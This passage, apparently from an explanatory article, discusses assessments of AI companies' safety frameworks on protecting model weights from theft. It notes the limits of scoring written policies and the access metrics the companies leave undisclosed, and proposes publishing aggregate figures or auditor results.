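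The scores cover risk management in general, including security against theft. The median score for risk treatment, the category that includes security, was 21%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies promised to develop protections later instead of specifying them, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept those promises.

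A low score doesn't prove that a company's weights are easy to steal, because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which they acknowledge may differ from what the companies do. A company with excellent controls would score badly if its framework was vague, and a company could score well by promising a great deal and doing little. Companies have also revised their frameworks since the assessment, so the individual scores may be out of date.

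Neither Anthropic's February list of weight-security controls nor OpenAI's framework says how many people have access, how old the oldest credential is, how long it takes to revoke access to weights, or how many exceptions are open. Anthropic comes closer on standing access because it requires privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, but an account that can keep renewing its access may still have it all year.

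Anthropic withheld some details for public safety, and a list of administrators or untested routes would help an attacker. Totals would help much less. If a company published that four people could each access its weights acting alone, an attacker would still have to find out who they were. A company that considers even totals too risky to publish could show them to its auditor and publish only which measures passed, which failed and which the auditor couldn't determine either way.
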